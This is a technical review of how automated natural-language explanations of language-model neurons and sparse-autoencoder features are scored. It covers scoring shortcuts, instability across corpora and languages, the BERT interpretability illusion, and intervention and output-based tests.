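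Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less compute and no capable language model. A small model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures whether activating texts are more similar to one another than to other texts. Most results were close to chance, and the correlation with the human results was only 0.48. The method compares whole texts, but a feature often depends on one token.

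Neither method solves the problem of the random network. The "record" feature would presumably do very well on the intruder test, since four of the texts would have the same word marked.

### Fuzzing items that give away the answer

One explanation from Heap and colleagues' random network is harder to defend than the one for "record". It describes the token "ol" as part of various words and scores 0.926, but the five example texts printed with it contain "undaunted" twice, "vaunted", "headhunted" and "Haunted", so the feature apparently activates on the ending "-unted". A wrong explanation could get such a score if the scorer can find the right answers without relying on the explanation.

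In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen wrote rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the text, to see whether they could still score highly. Some of the test items came from Neuronpedia, which stores past fuzzing runs for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 texts that activate the feature and five that do not.

The software marks tokens differently in the two groups. In an activating text, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that text. The other texts have no activations, so it marks n tokens at random positions in each, where n is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. This average includes tokens below the 30 percent threshold, so n is usually larger than the number of marks in an activating text.

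Suppose feature 4,127 activates at 9.2 on "350" in "preheat the oven to 350", and at about 1 on "oven" and "to". Only "350" reaches the 30 percent threshold, so this text has three active tokens but one mark. If the other activating texts are similar, n is 3 and every non-activating text has three marks. Anyone can then answer every item correctly by saying yes to texts with one mark and no to texts with three.

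In the real runs, activating texts had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6. Chen's count rule is to answer yes unless the number of marks equals n. Over 1,001 runs on 500 random features, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally scored the runs, which were given the explanations.

The count rule has to be told n, which a scorer would not know. Chen therefore tried rules that need only the marks. One says yes if a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run, and another says yes if the marks form one unbroken stretch. Chen found these rules after seeing the data, then fixed them and preregistered a test on 500 new features:

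| Rule or scorer | GPT-2, first 500 features | GPT-2, 500 new features | Gemma 2 2B, 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count rule, told n | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| Language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

The advantage remained on GPT-2, at 0.902 against 0.844 for the simpler counting rule. The Gemma sample is too small to show whether rules without n beat the scorers there. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the original software. The reconstruction reproduced the stored item order in all 2,030 runs, which makes a serious mistake unlikely.

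EleutherAI's current software has a different flaw. In 32-token texts, it always marks the same position when the feature is inactive, but marks that position in only 4.3 percent of activating texts. A rule that checks only whether this position is marked scores 0.978. Heap and colleagues used a version of this software, so a similar cue might explain the "-unted" score, although Chen did not examine their items. Counting marks is less useful for passing Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, because the intruder has about as many marks as the other texts have on average.

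Language models do not necessarily exploit the marks, even though a rule can. Chen gave each non-activating text the marks of an activating one, which reduced the count rule's score to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B's score, 0.861 on the original items, changed by only 0.001, so it had evidently not been counting marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed some sign of using their position. It accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, compared with 4 points for Llama, though these texts may also have been harder to judge.

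### Simulation and the credit for choosing the right text

Simulation has no marks, but a rule can still exploit the position of the peak, which is nearly always the middle token in Neuronpedia's stored texts. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for every other token gives an average correlation of 0.732 over the 500 features. The arithmetic is simple when a feature is active only on middle tokens:

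r = √[(1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²)]

Here π is the share of tokens that are in the middle, and κ is the standard deviation of the activations on middle tokens divided by their mean. For 20 texts with equal peaks and five inactive texts, all 17 tokens long, π is 1/17 and κ is 0.5, so the correlation is 0.89 regardless of the explanation's content.

A subtler problem affects the top-and-random test sets that Bills and colleagues used. A scorer can earn credit by recognising which texts are active, or by finding the active tokens within them. Chen separates the two with a standard identity:

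r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

The within-text correlation, r_w, compares the true and predicted activations after subtracting each text's average. The between-text correlation, r_b, compares those averages, with longer texts counting for more. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

If a scorer predicts the same activation for every token in a text, the first term disappears and η̂ is 1. The score is then r_b η, which cannot exceed η. Suppose a test has two texts of four tokens, with activations (0, 0, 0, 8) and (0, 0, 0, 0). The averages are 2 and 0, and one seventh of the variance lies between the texts, so η is 0.38. A scorer that predicts 5 for every token of the first text and 0 for every token of the second gets 0.38 without identifying the token with the activation of 8.

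Mixing the most active texts with random ones makes η larger. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. A rule that predicts 1 for the five most active texts, which are listed first in each file, scored 0.227. GPT-4 did not see the texts in that order, so it could not have used this rule, but its score is low enough that it could have come entirely from recognising the right kind of text.

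An explanation like "recipes" may deserve this credit, because it correctly identifies many of the texts that activate feature 4,127. However, it does not identify which tokens in those texts activate the feature. The combined correlation cannot show whether an explanation gets the texts or the tokens right, but reporting the within-text part separately would show this.

### What remains after removing the cues

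Chen built a cleaner test from ordinary web text for 49 of the GPT-2 features. The test used about ten 64-token passages per feature, half of them random and half containing an activation at a random position. Predicting an activation at the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003.

The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among stated options instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, where each feature gets another feature's explanation. The real explanation scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within texts, so Jev was mostly using the explanations to find the right tokens. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed a smaller gap, with 0.194 for real explanations and 0.019 for shuffled ones.

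These results show that automatic explanations can contain information about when features activate. The results come from one SAE on a small, old model, and Jev's training data and design are not public.

Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. Jev's scores on the stored texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the clean texts, and of 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. By the criterion fixed in advance, the cue had a detectable effect but was not shown to distort the rankings. This is only weak evidence that the rankings are sound, because Chen could not establish that the test would detect a distorted ranking. A position cue that Chen planted in clean texts raised the scores but hardly changed the order of the features, so there was little distortion to detect.

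Comparisons between SAEs are similarly uncertain. Paulo and colleagues reported that a larger SAE on Gemma 2 9B scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than a smaller one. Removing the mark cues changed Llama's gap between the two by only 0.004, but Llama did not reproduce the larger SAE's advantage with or without the cues.

### Reporting a score beside its baselines

Chen proposes that researchers choose a set of explanation-free rules in advance and report the best rule's score, S, beside the scorer's. A score then counts as evidence for an explanation only if

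score with the real explanation > S, and score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S

Both conditions are needed because a scorer might beat every rule about marks and positions without using the explanation. For instance, it could accept marks on "350" and reject marks on "the" because "350" looks more meaningful. The shuffled explanation would then score well too.

The standard is strict, and failing it does not make an explanation false. On Neuronpedia's stored texts, Jev scored 0.478, while the middle-token rule scored 0.720 on the same features. Yet Jev's score clearly depended on the explanations, since it kept only 6 percent of that score when they were shuffled. The score proves little because the items were too easy to answer without an explanation.

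Suppose the explanation "numbers that state a measurement" scores 0.85 for feature 4,127. If a rule that ignores the explanation and just counts marks scores 0.97 on the same items, the 0.85 is weak evidence for the explanation. If the best such rule and a shuffled explanation both score 0.50, the 0.85 is good evidence that the explanation describes when the feature activates. To claim that the model learned the feature in training, researchers would also need to compare the model with a random network, as Heap and colleagues recommend.

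## Whether explanations hold on different data

Even when an explanation scores above its baselines, the score applies only to the kind of text used in the test. Few researchers have tested whether an explanation generated from one corpus still works on another. More often, they repeat the whole procedure on new text and compare the results. This shows how much explanations and scores depend on the corpus, but it does not test any one explanation outside its own corpus.

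### What a single corpus can hide

An explainer can describe only what its examples contain. Van der Ben and colleagues searched a sample of the Pile, a large mixed text collection, for texts that activate features of the small model Pythia-160M. They found at least one text for 258 features. In a Wikipedia sample of the same size, they found texts for only 215 of these.

The corpus also affects which activations look strong. On general web text, feature 4,127 activates most strongly on oven temperatures, at around 9. In a collection of medicine leaflets, its strongest activations would be on doses, at around 3, and the explainer would write "doses of medicine". Each corpus would produce an explanation that fits its own strongest examples but doesn't describe the feature as a whole.

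A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is harder still to explain. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that activates on only one token in 10,000, when the text mentions either Socrates or Los Angeles. If Los Angeles produces the stronger activations, the top examples will all concern the city and the explanation will leave out Socrates. Random test texts will rarely expose the omission, because a sample of 3,200 random tokens has about a 73 percent chance of containing no activation of either kind.

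Zhang and Wang also found that, across hundreds of SAEs, the features contributing most to the total activation were systematically less interpretable than the rest. The ten most frequently active features typically accounted for 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, although the SAEs had thousands of features. An average score that counts every feature equally gives these ten almost no weight.

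### The BERT interpretability illusion

The best-known demonstration of the problem predates explanations written by language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that the final layer produced at a special token standing for the whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron's activation.

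Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or random ones. Two annotators judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of strongly activating sentences and 14 percent of the random sets.

Neuron 221 looked easy to explain on the Quora data. The sentences that activated it most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" and Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". On Wikipedia text, the top sentences described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described people taking things out, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Anyone who had seen only one dataset would have had a clear explanation and no reason to doubt it. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns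 across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to two properties of the data and the model. First, the datasets occupy separate regions of the model's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell most of them apart from the activations alone. Second, the model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents what they share. In a different dataset, a different group of similar sentences lies furthest along the direction. Annotators found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons, and those patterns changed between datasets just as readily. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since some found patterns far more often than others.

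A neuron's top ten sentences from one dataset often activated it more strongly than its top ten from another. In 62 percent of comparisons between two datasets on the same neuron, the two ranges of top-ten activations did not overlap, so every top-ten sentence from one dataset activated the neuron less than any from the other.

Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of word–neuron pairs showed a steady trend, in which a common word became more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. In 1.9 percent of pairs, a steady trend appeared in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce. The neurons therefore had some meaning, but the top ten sentences were a poor guide to it.

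The study is now mostly of historical interest because it covers 25 neurons in one layer of an old model, and later researchers have moved to SAE features, which are usually easier to describe. The problem remains with SAEs, however. For feature 4,081 of an SAE on Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, van der Ben and colleagues obtained four explanations from four corpora: titles and headings, the end of a phrase, passive constructions with "by", and assembly language.

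### Repeating the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues wanted to know how much a feature's score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They worked with SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, usually with about 250 features per experiment, and scored explanations by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They changed one choice at a time:

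- For the corpus, they wrote and scored new explanations on the Pile, on the web collection C4, on Wikipedia and on source code from GitHub.
- For the random draw, they stayed with the Pile and five times chose ten examples at random from each feature's 100 strongest.
- For the explainer, they compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini on the same examples.
- For the wording, they scored each explanation and three paraphrases of it on the same test texts.

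Their main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares differences between features with differences between repeated scores for the same feature:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, so all the variation lies between features. An ICC near 0 means that a feature's score in one run reveals almost nothing about its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores disagree even more than that. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. The table gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second:

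| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Random draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

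Rewording an explanation had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that these scores depended on meaning rather than phrasing. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and scored them, which might have made the scores more consistent, but simulation still had an ICC of 0.797 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases. Changing the corpus or the sample removed most of the agreement between scores.

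The low ICC values for fuzzing can be explained by scores near chance. Average fuzzing scores lay between about 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. If almost every feature scores near chance, the features differ too little for the ICC to be high, whatever the cause of those scores. The low values therefore don't establish Van der Ben and colleagues' conclusion that fuzzing responds to surface wording. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced the task, obtained much higher fuzzing scores for some explanations, so the result may not apply to their version.

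Average scores can hide this kind of disagreement. If three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in one run and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the next, the average is 0.6 both times, although the best feature has become the worst. Similarly, across corpora on Pythia-160M, average detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 and average simulation scores between 0.567 and 0.705, but the ICCs were close to zero.

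To measure the effect on rankings, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from each run. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list, then divided the result by the value expected from random lists. They call this ratio lift, and a lift of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the lift was 0.68 across corpora, 0.82 across draws and 28 across paraphrases. Top-ten lists from different corpora shared fewer than one feature on average. A researcher who picks the ten best-explained features for closer study would probably pick ten others if the corpus changed.

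### A specialised unit or a noisy score

A feature may score well on web text and badly on Wikipedia because it is specialised. For example, a feature for assembly-language comments would rarely activate on Wikipedia, so a low score there would be correct. Or the score may be so noisy that it would have changed even on the same kind of text.

Van der Ben and colleagues use the Pile and C4 to separate feature specialisation from measurement noise. Both corpora consist largely of general web text, so specialised features should behave similarly on them. They report that agreement was poor even for this pair, and conclude that much of the instability is measurement noise. The evidence from the pair is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The paper does not list a separate ICC for the pair, and the lift it reports for the pair, 0.68, is identical to the value for all four corpora on Pythia-160M.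 The Pile also contains scientific papers and source code, so specialisation could still explain some of the instability.

The random draws are a better test because the corpus stays the same. In both models, simulation and purity scores agreed no better across draws than across corpora. A drop in these scores on a new corpus is therefore not evidence that a feature is specialised, since a new draw from the old corpus could have produced the same drop. The noise can be large. For feature 2,208 of Pythia-160M, three of the five draws produced the same explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but the simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008, while the detection score was 0.650 each time.

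Some of this noise may come from the experiment's design. On Pythia-160M, average simulation scores ranged from −0.124 in the fifth draw to 0.522 in the third, and chance alone can hardly move an average over more than 200 features that far. The five draws also ranked in the same order in the other model, where the fifth averaged −0.128 and the third 0.459. Something common to all features in a draw, perhaps the ranks of the chosen texts, probably shifted the scores. Each correlation may also rest on few data points, because the prompt printed in the paper calls for one predicted number per text, although the paper describes simulation as token-level. However, an equal shift for every feature would have left the feature rankings unchanged, and those also changed between draws.

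Noise in the scores does not explain why the explanations themselves changed. Van der Ben and colleagues say that explanations stayed similar even when scores did not, measuring similarity as the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the text. The average was 0.840 across corpora on Pythia-160M and 0.892 across draws. But the four unrelated explanations of feature 4,081 have a similarity of 0.814, so 0.840 is weak evidence that two explanations agree. The lower average across corpora is consistent with the content of explanations changing more with a new corpus than with a new draw.

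High scores do not show which explanation is right. Feature 63,699 of Apertus-8B was explained as "headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the Pile, "descriptions of physical properties" on C4, "attribution of statements" on Wikipedia and "assembly language code" on GitHub, with simulation scores between 0.677 and 0.823. Van der Ben and colleagues treat this feature as a stable case. It could equally be a new instance of the BERT illusion, with each explanation doing well only on the corpus it was generated from. Scoring the Pile explanation on the GitHub texts would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the study did not test explanations from one corpus on another.

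How much test data would be enough? Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the error for several metrics. For the AUC, the measured score lies within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √[ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)]

Here n is the number of test inputs and ρ is the share of positive ones. At 95 percent confidence with 10,000 inputs, ε is 0.03 if half the inputs are positive and 0.43 if one in a thousand is. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection on ten activating and ten inactive texts, for which ε is 0.61, more than the difference between guessing and a perfect score. A test of that size can therefore guarantee little, although these are worst-case limits and actual errors are usually smaller.

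Yan and colleagues also propose a practical check. They resample the test data with replacement, repeat the search for the best concept 100 times, and report the smallest set of concepts that accounts for at least 95 of the 100 results. They tried it on an image classifier, with methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts. The check shows how noise affects the results, but every resample comes from the same dataset, so it cannot show what a new dataset would contain. The formula has the same limit, because it assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the explanation is supposed to cover.

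### The same sentence in another language

Translation can change a text while keeping its meaning. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. Karne (2026) used this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, with a test of 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions that native speakers checked. Unlike van der Ben and colleagues, Karne kept the explanations fixed, using those that Neuronpedia already displayed for SAE features of Gemma 3 27B.

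Karne selected features that were active at the last token of both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation of it, and whose explanations described content, such as "political leaders", rather than spelling or language. If such an explanation is right, the feature should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it was not:

| Version of the sentence | Inactive at layer 16 | Inactive at layer 53 |
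|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature with the explanation "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. A reader could not predict this from the explanation. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of language most common in training. English accounts for 40 to 45 percent of web pages in a large public crawl and Serbian for less than 0.3 percent. These figures are consistent with that suggestion, though Karne did not examine the model's training data.

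The true gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than in these figures. Karne chose features that were active on English and Russian versions of the same sentences, which favours those two languages. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper limits. The comparison between Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic alphabets is more reliable, because the selection favours neither. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones.

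The experiment also tests the consistency of features more than the truth of particular explanations. The results hardly changed when Karne put back the features whose explanations were not about content. An inactive feature also does not mean that the model has failed to represent the meaning, because a more general feature may be active instead. But someone who uses the "Olympic athletes" feature to find texts about Olympic athletes will still miss some of them. Karne found similar results on two smaller Gemma 3 models but did not test other model families.

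One cause of such failures may be the choice of examples. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, explanations had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of 0.64, so a scorer using them missed more than a third of the activating items. The paper attributes the low recall to explanations that mainly reflect strong examples from one or a few languages. Karne suggests drawing the explainer's examples from several languages, but did not test whether this helps.

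Other studies test whether features transfer, but not whether their explanations do. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE features and trained on English could still do well in other languages, even though the most useful features overlapped little between languages. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), features that indicated whether a question was answerable worked well within individual datasets but transferred to other datasets with varying success. A classifier that combines many features can still work when some of them fail, but other features can't compensate when an explanation of a single feature fails.

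### Retrained SAEs and altered models

The features themselves can change even when the model and the data stay the same, because SAE training starts from random values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only these starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them or hardly any.

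Stable features, which nearly always reappeared, had higher detection scores than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many had perfect scores. Explanations of unstable features more often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and 38.9 percent of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3 percent for stable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy from their explanations alone.

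An unstable feature may still have a correct explanation, since it activates on certain texts in its own SAE. But the explanation describes one of several ways of dividing up the activations, and another training run would probably divide them differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs jointly covered much the same part of the activation space, so they were not pure noise. However, removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did. The study did not score a feature's explanation from one SAE on the matching feature in another. Two features with a similarity of 0.7 could still activate on different texts, so even a stable feature's explanation might not transfer.

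Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose, changes the model itself, and there appears to be no published test of whether explanations written for a model's features still hold afterwards. The closest evidence concerns pruning, which shrinks a model by removing some of its weights. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B remained about as interpretable and accurate when applied to pruned versions of these models. Explanations that hold after pruning could still fail after fine-tuning, because pruning is meant to preserve what a model does and fine-tuning is meant to change it.

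## Testing explanations with new inputs and interventions

Researchers can write their own inputs to test an explanation, since ordinary text rarely contains the best test cases. They can also change a unit's activation and observe the model's output, which is the most direct way to check a claim about what the unit does.

### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's neuron explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues applied both methods to explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had generated with GPT-4. They drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 whose explanations ranked best by OpenAI's own measure, with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

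The observational test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and put each one into a sentence. If the neuron stayed inactive, the researchers counted a false positive. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those strings fit the explanation.

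One neuron had the explanation "days of the week". It was active in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday evenings but not in one about Thursdays, and it was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so roughly a third of the inputs that fit an explanation failed to activate the neuron, and half of the inputs that activated the neuron did not fit its explanation. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons, so the explanations contained some information.

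Testing a neuron on sentences written to match its explanation reveals false positives that rarely appear in the few random texts used for simulation. If a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", about half of these sentences will contain "2001", which does not activate the neuron.

The intervention test checks whether a neuron carries a concept through to the output. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024, and given "The year after 2000 is", it continues with 2001. The researchers run the first prompt again, but replace the neuron's activation with its value from the second. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. In general, the test requires

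output(b, with a set to a(s)) = output(s)

where b is the prompt that the model processes, s is the prompt that supplies the new value, and a(s) is the neuron's activation on s. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron had the required effect. They also swapped groups of neurons whose explanations, about 80,000 in total, mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. They swapped from 1 to 100 percent of the neurons in a layer, starting with those that GPT-4's explanations linked most confidently to the concept. This worked about as well as choosing neurons at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words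 worked much better than either.

### What the failed interventions count against

A single neuron may be the wrong unit to test, because a correct explanation of it could easily fail the test if many other neurons carry the same information. Huang and colleagues partly agree, since even their best method needed hundreds of neurons to change an answer. But this does not explain the results with groups. Groups chosen by correlation had much stronger effects than equally large groups chosen from the same layers using GPT-4's explanations, so the explanations were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. The comparison was not quite equal, because the correlation method used activations on the test inputs themselves.

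Another reply is that an explanation of what activates a neuron makes no claim about the neuron's causal role. OpenAI had asked GPT-4 only what the activating texts had in common. This is a good defence of the explanations' truth, and it leaves the false positives and misses as the real evidence against them. But it does not justify using the explanations to edit a model, since on most of these tasks choosing neurons at random would have worked about as well as choosing them by their explanations.

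Vague wording makes both tests harder to interpret. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. A neuron that ignores question marks therefore confirms or refutes the explanation depending on the reading. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests and suggested that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations.

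The audit covers an old explainer and neurons of an old model, so its results are no longer a good guide to current explanation methods. Later researchers kept its distinction between inputs and effects, and began to write separate explanations for each.

### Explaining what a unit does to the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the explainer lists of tokens that a unit promotes or suppresses. They obtain the lists in two ways. Vocabulary projection takes the direction v that the unit adds to the residual stream and calculates

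token scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

where W is the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens and LayerNorm is a rescaling step. This needs no text at all. The other method, token change, runs 32 short random prompts through the model with the unit's activation held at a high value, and records which tokens' scores change most. For feature 4,127, either list might begin with "degrees" and "milligrams".

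The researchers tested how well these explanations, and ordinary ones based on activating texts, described both the inputs that activate a unit and the unit's effect on outputs. For the input test, a language model read the explanation and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The explanation passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model containing the unit continued openings such as "I think" while the researchers held the unit's activation high. They repeated this with two random units, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the explanation, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

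The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed, with the input test first and the output test second:

| Basis of the explanation | Gemma 2 2B, SAE features | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 / 54.9 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
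| All three, one explanation from the combined data | 66.6 / 64.9 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| All three, explanations joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

On Gemma, explanations based on activating texts did better on inputs, while those based on tokens did better on outputs. Combining methods did better than any single method on both. The other results fit this pattern less well. On Llama's SAE features, explanations based on activating texts predicted outputs about as well as those based on token change. On neurons, combining all three methods did no better on outputs than vocabulary projection alone.

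The input results for SAE features and neurons are not comparable. A neuron usually has some activation on every sentence, so a worthless explanation would pass about half the time. If an SAE feature stays inactive on all ten sentences, its averages are equal and the explanation fails.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 Gemma features, using explanations that had passed both tests. The two were similar for 41 features and unrelated for 13. For the rest, the output explanation was either more general or described a different aspect of the same feature. One feature in the paper activates on business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

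*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) found even less overlap among 215 Gemma features with well-supported explanations of both input and output. In 29 percent, input and output had the same meaning. In 64 percent, the meanings differed but were clearly connected, as with a feature that activates on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The researchers found no connection in the remaining 7 percent, which include a feature that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A language model helped sort the features, and what counts as a connection is a matter of judgement, but both studies suggest that an input explanation often fails to describe a feature's effect.

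This matters most for steering, where researchers amplify or suppress a feature to change what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features whose activating texts matched a concept were relatively ineffective for steering towards it. Features that made the model more likely to write the concept's words worked much better.

Even a list of the tokens a feature promotes can be misleading. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, describe two features that both activate on "green" and promote words for green. When the model was asked about the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerned green as a colour code. When the model was asked for that code, suppressing this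 feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

Goel and colleagues collected ten such groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 which feature in each group would change the answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right feature always first) to 1 (always last), so random guessing averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the activating texts, and improved to 0.355 when also given the promoted tokens and a list of the later features that each candidate influences. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the groups because their features were hard to tell apart, but the near-chance result from activating texts fits the other evidence.

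Output explanations may not describe what a feature does at normal strength, because they are tested by holding its activation at a high value. The effect also depends on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which steering effects varied with the prompt and were sometimes the opposite of those intended.

### Writing inputs from an explanation

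The idea of testing an explanation on inputs made to fit it also works for images. In *CoSy* (2024), an image generator draws pictures from the explanation, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC, with the generated pictures as the positive items. The other is

(mean on generated pictures − mean on photographs) / standard deviation on photographs

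Generating new inputs from an explanation and checking whether they activate the feature is a good way to catch explanations that are too broad, but it misses ones that are too narrow. Given "numbers in various contexts" for feature 4,127, a language model would write sentences with dates and chapter numbers, which would not activate the feature. Given "oven temperatures in recipes", it would write only recipes, and the explanation would pass because every sentence would activate the feature, even though the feature also activates on doses and distances. Showing raters only the inputs with the strongest activations does the opposite, catching narrow explanations and missing broad ones. With generated images, the test can also mislead if the generator draws the concept badly or if the neuron responds to the look of generated pictures.

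*FADE* (2025), the framework for language models that introduced purity, therefore reports four measures separately. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes how they work in practice:

| Measure | What should happen if the explanation is right | What a low score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts written from the explanation activate the unit more than random texts | The explanation is wrong, too broad or too vague |
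| Responsiveness | Natural texts that fit the explanation activate the unit more than those that do not | The unit misses ordinary examples of the concept |
| Purity | The strongest activations come from texts that fit | The unit also responds to something else |
| Faithfulness | Steering the unit makes the model's writing fit the explanation | The unit does not promote the concept it responds to |

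Comparing the four scores helps to locate problems that an average would hide. "Oven temperatures in recipes" should have high clarity but low purity, because doses and distances also activate feature 4,127. The explanation of the business-competition feature could score well on the first three measures and badly on faithfulness, even though it describes the feature's inputs correctly.

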